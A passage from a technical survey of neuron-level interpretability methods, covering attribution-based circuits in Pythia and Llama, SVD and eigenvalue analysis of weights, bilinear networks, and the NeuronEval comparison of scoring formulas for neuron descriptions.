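Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, reported an even smaller circuit for subject-verb agreement. They studied the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using phrases like "The key to the cabinet". They found most of the candidate neurons with RelP and added a few that other methods had identified as important. Removing three redundant neurons left a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, the head carries the subject's number to the end of the phrase, and the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb.

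Yao and colleagues measured the model's preference for the correct verb as a difference in log probability, which averaged 3.48. Setting the circuit's activations to their average values lowered the preference to 0.76, a 78% fall that they call the circuit's necessity. Replacing the activations with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number shifted the preference to −2.29, 83% of the way to its value on that other sentence, which they call the circuit's sufficiency. On 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia, necessity was 73% and sufficiency was 82%.

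Much of this effect passes through the attention head. On the original task, the head alone had a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%. The ten subject neurons still matter, because they act largely through the head, but a count of neurons can leave out much of what produces the effect.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the choice of attribution method matters. RelP and integrated gradients agreed on 44 of the 50 highest-ranked neurons, and all 18 neurons in the circuit were among the top 35 in both rankings. They normally measured a neuron's effect without counting routes through other MLP blocks. When they included those routes, 42 of the top 50 neurons stayed in the top 50, but only 356 of the top 1,024 stayed in the top 1,024. A short list of candidates may therefore be reliable even when the rest of the ranking is not.

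The size of a circuit also depends on training, so the grammar task alone does not guarantee a small one. Early in training, when the model had already learned the task, it needed about 555 neurons at the subject position to reach 50% necessity and sufficiency, compared with about 31 at the end. In eight training runs of a smaller Pythia model with different random seeds, the final number ranged from 6 to 58. Two other runs had sudden rises in training loss, and one of them ended with 255.

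### Contributions in image classifiers

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to calculate how much each channel in ResNet-50 contributed to the score of the predicted class on 50,000 photographs. A channel is the output map of one filter. In every layer they studied, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. Contributions could also be negative, so a highly active channel might lower the predicted class's score.

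Melander and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the contributions instead of the activations. This produced "modes", groups of channels that tend to contribute together. To test a mode, they removed its highest-weighted channels. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from two modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class with little effect on others. Across the classes they tested, removing channels chosen from contributions was more effective than removing channels chosen from activations.

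The results were weaker in a vision transformer, partly because ablating an entire MLP block lowers its performance by only about 10%. But this network clearly shows that representing a class differs from helping to recognise it. In the deeper half of the residual stream, Melander and colleagues found groups of coordinates whose activations were associated with a particular class, yet ablating them hurt other classes more than that class. A screen based on activations would have selected these coordinates, even though some of them apparently hinder recognition of the class they represent.

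### Are the important neurons interpretable?

Attribution is useful as a screen because it narrows the search to neurons the model uses. A researcher can then compare a neuron's description with its effect on the output, as Arora and colleagues did with the "say a capital" neuron. A neuron would fail this test if its activation fit the description but had no effect on the behaviour.

However, the attribution score does not favour neurons that are easy to describe, and a polysemantic neuron such as OR can score highly. Arora and colleagues met a version of this problem in practice when twelve neurons appeared in their circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. These neurons are always active and seemed to provide no task-specific information, so the researchers removed them by hand.

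The descriptions provide mixed evidence. Arora and colleagues used an existing set of machine-written descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron, a language model had proposed 20 descriptions, and a second model had identified the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. Many of the results are vague or miss the neuron's role in the circuit:

| Layer and neuron | Machine-written description (shortened) | Role or pattern that Arora and colleagues found |
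| --- | --- | --- |
| 17, 4140 | Words for qualities or categories | Activates on plural nouns in several languages |
| 19, 12056 | References to objects or concepts | Responds to plural subjects in English |
| 21, 10677 | "And" before lists | Contributes when a sum ends in 1 |
| 28, 10436 | Years ending in 7 | Contributes when a sum ends in 7 |

For the first two neurons, Arora and colleagues found the grammatical pattern by reading the examples that activated them most, so a better description may exist even when the automatic one is poor. But the shortcut of relying on the strongest examples misdescribes neuron OR. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* recounts a similar "illusion" of meaning in single BERT neurons, which researchers attributed to peculiarities of the dataset, local similarities in BERT's representations and annotators' errors.

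The last two rows come from 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible final digit, Arora and colleagues looked for neurons whose attribution scores separated sums ending in that digit from all others. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random sum with the digit has a higher score than a random sum without it. A value of 0.5 is chance, and values near 0 or 1 indicate good separation. The neuron for sums ending in 1 had an AUROC of 0.999, and every digit had at least one neuron with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

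As a control, Arora and colleagues also looked for neurons that track the remainder when a sum is divided by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factors with 10, AUROC stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. The digit neurons are therefore unlikely to be accidents of searching many neurons.

However, the AUROC describes attribution scores, which depend on the gradient as well as the activation. A neuron that activated for every sum but promoted only answers ending in 1 could have high attribution scores for those sums and low scores for the others. "Sums ending in 1" would then describe the neuron's effect but not its activation. This would also explain why a description written to predict activations might not mention arithmetic.

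Yao and colleagues' circuit shows a clearer match between activation and role. Its ten subject neurons activate strongly on plural subjects, while their activations on singular subjects are similar to those on words that are not nouns. The label "plural detector" therefore describes both when they activate and when they don't. The neurons that influence the verb are harder to characterise, since some promote the correct form and others seem to oppose it.

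Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better descriptions of neurons and better ways to group them. They also chose 23 of the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit because those neurons had meaningful descriptions, so the selection cannot show how common interpretable neurons are among those with high attribution. A direct test would compare how well descriptions predict the activations of all 257 neurons and of 257 random neurons from the same layers.

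## Eigenvalues and singular values of the weights

Clancy hoped that the eigenvalue spectrum of a neuron's weights would give clues to its role. But only square matrices have eigenvalues, and an ordinary neuron has just a list of weights, w. The obvious square matrix to build from w, wwᵀ, has a single non-zero eigenvalue, the squared length of w. In the example network, this eigenvalue is 4 for neurons A and B and 8 for AND and OR. AND and OR have the same weights, (2, 2), and differ only in their biases, −3 and −1, which do not affect the eigenvalue.

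One way to include the bias is to treat it as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) does this for whole blocks of a transformer. In the example network, the squared lengths become 5 for A and B, 17 for AND and 9 for OR. This separates AND from OR, but a single number still cannot show which features a neuron responds to.

### The spectrum of a layer

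A layer's weights form a matrix W with one row per neuron. W is rarely square, so researchers use its singular values, the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the matrix as a sum:

W = σ1 u1 v1ᵀ + σ2 u2 v2ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the layer's input, the matching u is the pattern it produces across the neurons before their nonlinearity, and the singular value σ is the strength of the connection. For the example network,

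WᵀW = [[12, 8], [8, 12]]

This matrix has an eigenvalue of 20 along the direction A + B and an eigenvalue of 4 along A − B. Neither direction is a feature, although the network has a dedicated neuron for each feature.

Researchers often call the sum of the squared singular values the matrix's energy. The direction A + B accounts for 20/24 of it, or 83%. If we keep only this direction, neuron A's weights change from (2, 0) to (1, 1). With its bias of −1, it now fires only when both features are present. Neuron B does the same, so the network's two cleanest detectors both compute AND.

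The SVD misses the features because its directions must be perpendicular. The first is the direction that W stretches most, the second is the one W stretches most among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. Features need not be perpendicular, and in superposition they can't all be, because there are more features than dimensions. The pentagon described earlier stores five features in two dimensions, 72 degrees apart. An SVD returns only two directions, and since no two of the five features are perpendicular, at most one of those directions can match a feature.

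The decomposition can miss even perpendicular features when their singular values are equal. If the example network contained only neurons A and B, both eigenvalues would be 4, and A + B and A − B would be as valid an answer as A and B. When singular values are close but not equal, a little noise in the weights can mix their directions.

The spectrum also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we multiply neuron A's input weights and bias by 10 and divide its output weights by 10, a ReLU network still computes the same function. But the eigenvalues of WᵀW become about 408 and 12, and the top direction becomes almost exactly feature A.

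### Energy and function

Trained layers often concentrate their energy in a few directions. *HalfNet* (2026) gives the example of a digit classifier with 64 neurons in its first layer, each connected to all 784 pixels. Nine of the 64 singular directions hold 60% of the energy and 17 hold 80%. This concentration is useful for compressing the layer, but it doesn't show that any of those directions is interpretable.

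Random matrix theory provides a baseline for the singular values. If a large matrix has m rows, n columns (with m > n) and independent random entries with standard deviation s, nearly all its singular values lie between s(√m − √n) and s(√m + √n). In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the input weights of an MLP block form a 16,384 × 4,096 matrix, so the range would be 64s to 192s. Values outside this range suggest that training has added structure.

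*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) applies this kind of test to BERT, Pythia and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Some types of weight matrix stayed close to the prediction for random matrices, while others departed from it at both ends of the spectrum. Where they departed, the singular vectors overlapped with the main directions of variation in the model's activations. A screen that kept only the largest singular values would therefore miss some learned structure.

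Experiments that remove the smaller singular values have given conflicting results. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) decomposed the changes training made to each weight matrix. Keeping 50 directions per matrix preserved about 88% of the energy but left the model performing at chance. By contrast, *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports that the leading directions preserved at least 99.26% of test accuracy in small networks that had grokked, that is, generalised long after fitting their training data. The same number of random directions preserved at most 22.7%.

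However, when the researchers trained one kind of network from different random starting weights, the top 60 directions overlapped no more than random subspaces did. A set of directions can therefore be sufficient for a task but may not appear again in another network.

### Singular vectors as units

Some singular vectors of a language model's weights are directions in the residual stream, and we can describe them with tokens. We multiply the vector by the matrix that converts the stream into token scores and use the highest-scoring tokens as its description. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) cites earlier findings that the singular vectors of MLP and attention matrices often give readable clusters of tokens.

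*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) decomposes the output matrices of three open models without running them. Gemma 2's matrix had prominent clusters of pre-nineteenth-century English spellings, and the analysis of GPT-OSS-120B recovered a known "glitch token", a token that makes a model behave strangely. These results describe the output matrix rather than the neurons in earlier layers.

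Davis Brown and colleagues judged qualitatively that singular directions in image classifiers were sometimes more interpretable than neurons. The top direction was systematically less interpretable. In one network trained on ImageNet, it tended to represent something like fur or hair, which many classes share. A large singular value may therefore indicate a common pattern rather than a specific one.

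*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* treats each pair of singular vectors in an MLP matrix as a "Detector-Effector Unit", in which one vector detects a pattern and the other determines what the unit writes. In GPT-2 models, the method identified the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an extra network. But a singular direction of the input weights spreads across many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so these units do not generally remain separate in the block's output.

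Ahmad and colleagues selected directions by their effect on the model instead of by their singular values. They multiplied each direction by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, then trained these numbers to preserve the model's predictions with as few directions as possible. On tasks such as choosing between "he" and "she", only a small subset of directions mattered. An attention head that earlier researchers had assigned a single function contained several overlapping functions. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some directions remain hard to interpret.

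Manvi and Tajreen argue that decomposing a whole matrix hides local structure. They divided the output weights of Gemma 2's MLP blocks into tiles of 512 neighbouring neurons and decomposed each tile separately. They measured how much of the block's output on Wikipedia text lay along each direction, minus the amount along a random one. In layer 12, the average was 0.122 for the tiles' directions, 0.015 for those of the whole matrix and 0.018 for the output weights of individual neurons. In layers 6 and 18, the average for individual neurons was only 0.001.

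This comparison seems to favour the tiles unfairly. The default settings divide the 9,216 neurons into 18 tiles and take two directions from each, giving 36. The directions of a whole-matrix SVD are perpendicular, so 36 of them can capture an average of at most 1/36 of the energy, or 0.028. Directions from different tiles can overlap, and they can average 0.122 only if many of them capture the same part of the output. Manvi and Tajreen also note that high energy does not make a direction meaningful, and they do not describe what the directions represent.

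### Gated neurons

Clancy's idea works better for neurons that multiply two weighted sums, because such a neuron does have a spectrum. The simplest kind is a bilinear neuron, whose activation is

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

The matrix wvᵀ is square, and its entry in row i and column j is the weight on the product of inputs i and j. The order of the two inputs makes no difference to their product, so we can average the matrix with its transpose without changing the activation:

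S = (wvᵀ + vwᵀ) / 2

S sends every vector perpendicular to both w and v to zero, so it has at most two non-zero eigenvalues. To find them, let ŵ and v̂ be w and v rescaled to length 1. Multiplying S by their sum and difference gives

S(ŵ + v̂) = ½(w·v + |w||v|)(ŵ + v̂)

S(ŵ − v̂) = ½(w·v − |w||v|)(ŵ − v̂)

Both vectors keep their direction, so the eigenvalues are (w·v ± |w||v|)/2. For example, if w = (2, 1) and v = (1, 2), then w·v = 4 and |w||v| = 5, so the eigenvalues are 4.5 and −0.5. When both features are present, the input is (1, 1) and the activation is 3 × 3 = 9. The eigenvalues give the same result, since the squared projection of the input is 2 on the first eigenvector and 0 on the second, and 4.5 × 2 = 9.

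The table shows bilinear versions of three neurons from the example network.

| Neuron | w | v | Activation with neither, A, B, both | Eigenvalues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 and 0 |
| AND | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| OR | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0, 1, 1, 4 | 2 and 0 |

The spectrum now separates AND from OR without using a bias. Two eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign indicate that the neuron multiplies two perpendicular quantities, as AND does. But A and OR share a pattern with each other, and making A's weights 1.41 times as large would give it exactly OR's eigenvalues. The two eigenvalues depend only on the lengths of w and v and the angle between them, so they cannot show whether a neuron responds to one feature or several.

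Llama's neurons put one of the two sums through SiLU, which multiplies it by the factor σ described earlier. The activation is therefore

σ(v·x) × xᵀSx

For any one input, the SiLU neuron's activation is the bilinear activation multiplied by a positive number that is close to 1 when v·x is large and positive, 0.5 when it is zero, and close to 0 when it is large and negative. If w·x = −2 and v·x = −3, a bilinear neuron has an activation of 6 and the SiLU neuron only 0.28. The eigenvalues of S are thus a reasonable guide to the SiLU neuron's activation when the gate is open, but become a poor one as it closes.

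### Eigenvectors in bilinear networks

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained networks with bilinear neurons to avoid this problem. They did not score neurons individually. Instead, they chose an output direction, such as the score for the digit 5, and added up the matrices S of all the neurons, weighted by their contributions to that output. The eigenvectors e_i and eigenvalues λ_i of the combined matrix Q give the output exactly:

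output = Σ λ_i (e_i·x)²

Q includes the output weights, so multiplying a neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 does not change this spectrum.

On MNIST, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, so the method tends to find the same patterns across runs.

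Pearce and colleagues also tested the decomposition on a task with a known answer. A network had to label an image "true" if it resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. The decomposition consistently gave one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the picture. One eigenvector was enough because the projection onto it is squared, so an image and its negative can both give a large value.

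For language, Pearce and colleagues trained a small transformer on simple stories and used SAE features as the output directions. One feature activates on words like "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. Its matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, close to the pattern of the AND neuron. The feature does behave like AND, because it needs both a negation and a negative sentiment such as "bad". When the feature was active, the two eigenvectors alone predicted its activation with a correlation of 0.76. They say they cherry-picked this example.

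In a broader test on three models with 6 to 16 layers, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 for most SAE features, again counting only inputs on which the feature was active. However, the result depends heavily on the SAE's training time. In one model, training the SAE 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed. Pearce and colleagues also warn that eigenvectors may not be monosemantic, especially when many eigenvalues are large, because eigenvectors must be perpendicular. An earlier paper on the method, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), notes that its features do not necessarily have sparse activations.

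Existing gated models may be convertible. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinearity from the gates of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, while training it on 400 million more tokens. Its loss was about 0.05 higher than after the same extra training with the nonlinearity kept. The eigenvectors would then describe the converted model, which may have learned different neurons from the original's.

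### Weight lengths, biases and output weights

Although the length of a weight vector says little by itself, its combination with the bias might reveal superposition. In their sparse-probing study, Gurnee and colleagues considered n features that never occur together, arranged evenly around a circle of radius α. To recover each feature as exactly 1 and the others as 0, a ReLU layer needs

α² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = −α² cos(2π/n)

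Five features require weights of length 1.20 and a bias of −0.45. Ten require a length of 2.29 and a bias of −4.24, because neighbouring features are closer together and produce more interference. Long input weights with a large negative bias could therefore be a sign of superposition.

Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the length of each neuron's input weight vector by its bias in seven Pythia models, and found by far the strongest signs of superposition in the early layers. This fits their finding that many early neurons respond to unrelated phrases. They caution that other factors could produce the same pattern, and that their calculation concerns features stored in the residual stream, where one neuron is available to recover each feature.

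The product can be misleading as a score for single neurons. It is −2 for A and B, −2.8 for OR and −8.5 for AND, so AND looks most like a neuron in superposition even though it is a clean detector. A large negative bias may only mean that a neuron requires several conditions at once. The score also cannot be computed for models such as Llama, whose MLP blocks have no biases.

The cosine similarity between a neuron's input and output weights can also be computed from the weights alone. A transformer's MLP neurons read from and write to the same residual stream, so the two weight vectors have the same dimension. A similarity near 1 means that a positive activation strengthens the direction the neuron detects, and one near −1 means that it removes that direction. In 4,096 dimensions, the similarity between random vectors has a standard deviation of only 0.016, so even 0.1 would be unusual. The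 similarity helps describe what a neuron does with a direction, but not what the direction represents.

### Reading weights through the vocabulary

Projecting a neuron's output weights onto the vocabulary can suggest what the neuron does. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the output weights of some Pythia neurons that activate on sentence-ending punctuation by the model's output matrix. The neurons made most capitalised tokens more likely, especially words such as "Finally" and "However", and most lower-case tokens less likely. The lower-case exceptions included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help the model write web addresses. This would be easy to miss from the neurons' inputs alone.

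Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, automated a similar procedure called WeightLens. It describes the features of a transcoder, an add-on that researchers train to imitate an MLP block with a larger set of rarely active features. WeightLens has three steps:

- It projects a feature's input weights onto the vocabulary and selects tokens whose scores are at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations above the average, depending on the model.
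- It finds unusually strong connections from features in earlier layers and adds the tokens that describe those features.
- It runs the model on the candidate tokens and keeps those that activate the feature.

The last step matters because the vocabulary is large. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so if the scores were normally distributed, one or two tokens per feature would exceed 4 standard deviations by chance.

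WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma 2 and 25.4% in Llama 3.2. A language model judged these descriptions at least as good as activation-based ones in most respects. But the features more often activated on inputs that the descriptions did not cover, probably because many features also depend on context. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that the method captures such features poorly. They did not test it on ordinary neurons, which are more often polysemantic.

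### Inputs the weights do not determine

The weights determine a neuron's activation on every possible input, but not which inputs occur, so a change in the data can change what a neuron detects without changing the eigenvalues. If features A and B never appear together in the data, AND never fires, although its weight vector is as long as OR's, and OR still responds to either feature. If B never appears at all, OR becomes a perfect detector of A, and neuron B never fires.

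Manvi and Tajreen found that analyzing real gated neurons requires information about the inputs as well as the weights. When they decomposed one of the two sets of input weights in Gemma 2's gated MLP blocks, the resulting directions failed their tests. The directions passed after the researchers multiplied each neuron's weights by its average gate activation on Wikipedia text.

Analysing the weights can reveal responses that ordinary data rarely triggers. In one of their digit classifiers, Pearce and colleagues found eigenvectors with weight on pixels near the image's edge, which were active in fewer than 1% of examples. They used these eigenvectors to construct patterns confined to the edge. Adding the patterns to images caused more errors than adding randomly rearranged versions of them.

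## How the measurements compare in accuracy and cost

Researchers can check a score for neurons against cases with known answers, people's judgements, or other scores.

### The NeuronEval tests

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 formulas for scoring a description of a neuron. Each formula compares the neuron's activation on every input with a record of whether the description fits that input. Their framework, NeuronEval, covers the evaluations in 19 earlier studies.

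The first example uses an imaginary "pets" neuron and six pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires only on the dogs and the cat. The table gives scores for four descriptions of the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do either.

| Description | Share of activating pictures that fit | Share of fitting pictures that activate | IoU |
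| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first column gives a perfect score to "animal", which is too broad, and the second gives perfect scores to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU singles out "pet". The first column is what researchers measure when they show people a neuron's most activating images and ask whether a description fits, which is perhaps the most common test of all. (Oikarinen and colleagues call the first column recall and the second precision, because they treat the description as a prediction of the neuron. Sparse probing treats the neuron as a prediction of the concept, so there the names are the other way round.)

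Two of their tests generalise this example. The missing-labels test starts with the correct concept for a neuron and randomly deletes half of its labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of labels by adding them to random inputs, which makes the concept too broad. A good formula should give a lower score in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every formula to run from 0 to 1 and counted a score as lower if it fell by more than 0.001. A formula passed if its score fell for over 90% of neurons, both in real image and language models and in simulations of ideal neurons.

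In another test, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known concepts, such as those in the last layer of a classifier, where each neuron represents one class. They scored every pair of neuron and concept, then used AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, to measure whether the correct pairs scored highest. AUPRC is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every wrong one, and close to 0 for random guesses. The table gives the results for 13 of the formulas, averaged over real models.

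| Formula | Score fell with half the labels | Score fell with double the labels | Known concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.841 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.814 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.814 |
| Share of fitting inputs that activate | 46% | 100% | 0.804 |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 96% | 59% | 0.800 |
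| AUROC, label as predictor | 95% | 59% | 0.765 |
| AUROC, activation as predictor | 53% | 100% | 0.757 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.722 |
| Mean difference | 60% | 99% | 0.695 |
| Share of activating inputs that fit | 99% | 0% | 0.672 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | 0.661 |

Only the first five passed. They also passed when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random changes with real broader and narrower categories, such as a class of animal and its parent class. Weighted pointwise mutual information measures how much more common a concept is among activating inputs than among all inputs. It was borderline, because whether it passes depends on the weight given to the concept's overall frequency.

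A measurement can fail a test and still score well on known concepts. The share of fitting inputs that activate the neuron fails badly when labels are missing, yet it scored 0.804 on known concepts, almost as high as F1. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient, and they warn that last-layer neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones.

### Why rare concepts break many scores

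Most of the failures come from counting inputs where the neuron is silent and the concept is unlabelled, which are nearly all inputs when the concept is rare. Suppose a concept appears in one token per 1,000 and a neuron fires on exactly those tokens. Doubling the number of tokens labelled with the concept adds one wrong label per 1,000 tokens, so accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.999. If the concept appeared in a tenth of all tokens, accuracy would fall to 0.9. F1 falls by a third and IoU by half at either frequency, because neither formula counts the silent, unlabelled inputs.

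Mean difference has the opposite weakness. If we delete half the labels, the neuron still fires on every labelled token and almost no unlabelled one, so the gap between the two averages hardly changes. Correlation corrects this with information that a screen already has:

correlation = mean difference × √(p(1 − p)) / σ

Here p is the share of inputs with the concept and σ is the standard deviation of the neuron's activation. Halving the number of inputs labeled with a rare concept leaves the mean difference at about 1 but divides √p by 1.41, so the correlation falls to 0.71. Doubling the number halves the mean difference and multiplies √p by 1.41, so the correlation is again 0.71. Dividing by σ also removes the effect of a neuron's scale. In the example network, neuron A therefore has a higher correlation with feature A (1) than neuron OR does (0.69), although OR has the larger mean difference.

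Oikarinen and colleagues did not test plain mutual information, but we can calculate how it would do on the same ideal neuron. Its mutual information with the concept is 0.0114 bits. This falls to 0.0052 bits with half the labels and to 0.0094 bits with twice as many, and both falls exceed the threshold of 0.001. For a concept on one token in 10,000, the falls are only 0.0008 and 0.0002 bits, so mutual information fails both tests. Dividing it by the entropy of the neuron's firing helps, because the relative falls are then 53% and 14%.

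A neuron can also have a high AUROC for one digit without being specific to it. In the addition experiment by Arora and colleagues, a neuron with equally high attribution scores for sums ending in 1 and in 7, and equally low scores for the rest, would still have an AUROC of 0.94 for "ends in 1". Their best value, 0.999, rules this out for one neuron, but the 0.9 threshold they reported for every digit is too low to do so.

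The choice of inputs can also make a good formula unreliable. To save money, many studies calculate correlation on a sample in which half the inputs are the ones that activate the neuron most strongly and half are random. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. If a concept is present in one input in 1,000, the 25 random inputs have only about a 2.5% chance of including one of the extra labels. In their simulations, the score fell as it should in just 2.7% of trials. They report that the 2023 study in which GPT-4 explained GPT-2's neurons used this kind of sample. Its figure of 1.7% for well-explained neurons may therefore be too high.

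Cosine similarity passed both tests, but it changes when we add a constant to a neuron's activations. Such a constant has no functional meaning, because the next layer's biases could cancel it. Neuron A has activations of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and a cosine similarity of 1 with "feature A is present". If we add 1 to each activation, this drops to 0.89, and the description "any input at all" scores higher, at 0.95. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to the activations in a bird classifier, cosine similarity's score on known concepts fell below 0.05, and no other formula's score changed. Correlation is safer because it subtracts the averages first.

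### Comparing scores with human judgement

These formulas need a description or a label to produce a score. Klindt and colleagues' interpretability index, the image-similarity proxy described earlier, needs neither. It uses another image network to compare a neuron's five most activating images.

To check the similarity measure, Klindt and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which people saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that barely do, then had to pick which of two new images would activate it more. They had a program choose the new image most similar to one of the strongly activating ones. In the early layers of a ResNet-50, the program's agreement with people reached an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement was worse in later layers, so they used an early layer for most of their analysis.

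Neurons with a high index tended not to be active at the same time as the rest of the layer. The proposed explanation is that a neuron that fires alone has to represent an input by itself, while neurons that fire together can represent it jointly. Screening by co-activation requires only a record of activations, but it would penalise a clean detector that has a duplicate, and the evidence comes from one layer of one network.

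Klindt and colleagues also computed the index for sums of two neurons. Most sums scored lower than the better neuron of the pair, but a good fraction scored higher. The neurons with the highest index had the least to gain from being summed. Some low-scoring neurons may therefore carry part of a feature that screening neurons one at a time would miss.

In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, turned the experiment itself into a score. For each neuron or channel, a program sees the same two sets of example images and two new images, q+ and q−, of which only q+ strongly activates the unit. If s(q) is the image's average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones, then

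probability of a correct choice = σ(α × [s(q+) − s(q−)])

where σ turns any number into a probability and α controls how confident the program is. The machine interpretability score is the average of this probability over 20 such tasks. Zimmermann and colleagues set α using the human results for 5% of the units they had data on.

The human data covered 767 units in nine image models, with about 30 participants per unit. The machine score correlated with the human score at 0.80. Even a perfect machine score would be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.82, because 30 answers give only a rough estimate of how people do on a unit.

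As a stronger test, Zimmermann and colleagues used the score to predict results that nobody had collected yet. They computed it for all the untested units in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, and chose the 42 highest and 42 lowest in each network. The high groups averaged 0.99, and the low groups averaged 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers then ran the experiment with 236 people. Participants did best on the high group, worse on randomly chosen units and worst on the low group. The computed scores and the participants' scores had a correlation of 0.85.

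This is good evidence that the program can stand in for people at this task, but weaker evidence that the task measures interpretability as defined here, because the images come from the extremes of a unit's activations. Neuron OR would do very well, since its strongest input has both features and its weakest has neither, which makes them easy to tell apart. The task would never show an input with just one feature. When Klindt and colleagues used images closer to the middle of the range, their program's accuracy fell for both neurons and combinations of neurons.

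The score can also be high for uninteresting reasons. Zimmermann and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 with random weights already scored above chance, apparently because many of its units depend on colour. The average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suspect that more complex detectors replace simple ones. Across 835 models, more accurate classifiers also tended to have lower scores (correlation about −0.5). So a low score may mean that a unit detects something subtle rather than several unrelated things.

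### Agreement among rankings

Nobody has run experiments on this scale for the neurons of language models. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) tries to evaluate methods without a known answer by checking which ones agree. It uses six methods to rank neurons for concepts such as parts of speech in three older language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. These "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of a layer's output, as in some earlier studies.

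Three of the methods rank neurons by their weights in a linear probe and differ only in how they penalise large weights. The others are mean difference, IoU and the Gaussian probe that Antverg and Belinkov also studied. Fan and colleagues took each method's top 10, 30 and 50 neurons and measured the overlap between two lists as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. They also compared each method's list with a merged list from the other methods, which gave more weight to higher-ranked neurons. The table shows the averages for parts of speech in BERT.

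| Ranking | Overlap with each other method | Overlap with the merged list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean difference | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Probe with both penalties | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Probe with a penalty on absolute weights | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Probe with a penalty on squared weights | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian probe | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Mean difference agreed most with the other methods. It shared up to 66% of its top neurons with the probe that uses both penalties, but typical agreement was lower. An overlap of 0.269 means that two lists of equal length share about 42% of their neurons. Agreement also depended on the layer. Between layers 6 and 12 of BERT, the overlap with the merged list fell from 0.544 to 0.391 for the probe with both penalties, but only from 0.550 to 0.515 for mean difference.

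Fan and colleagues acknowledge that methods can agree and still be wrong, and that a group of similar methods can dominate the vote. Three of their six methods were variants of one probe, which is a reason to discount those three. Mean difference is not one of them, so its lead is more convincing. The Gaussian probe's low agreement with the other methods fits the earlier finding that it tends to memorise words.

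A ranking can instead be judged by how accurate a probe is when it uses only the top-ranked neurons, but this makes it hard to tell good rankings from mediocre ones because random neurons also do well. In BERT, a probe reached an accuracy of 0.81 with 30 random neurons and 0.92 with 100, while the top 100 neurons from the best ranking gave 0.98.

Mean difference did well here but poorly in NeuronEval because the two studies compare different things. Fan and colleagues ranked neurons for a fixed concept. NeuronEval's altered-label tests compare how well different concepts describe a fixed neuron, and its known-concept test compares neuron-concept pairs. So mean difference may still be a good way to find candidate neurons for a concept, while correlation is better for deciding what a candidate represents.

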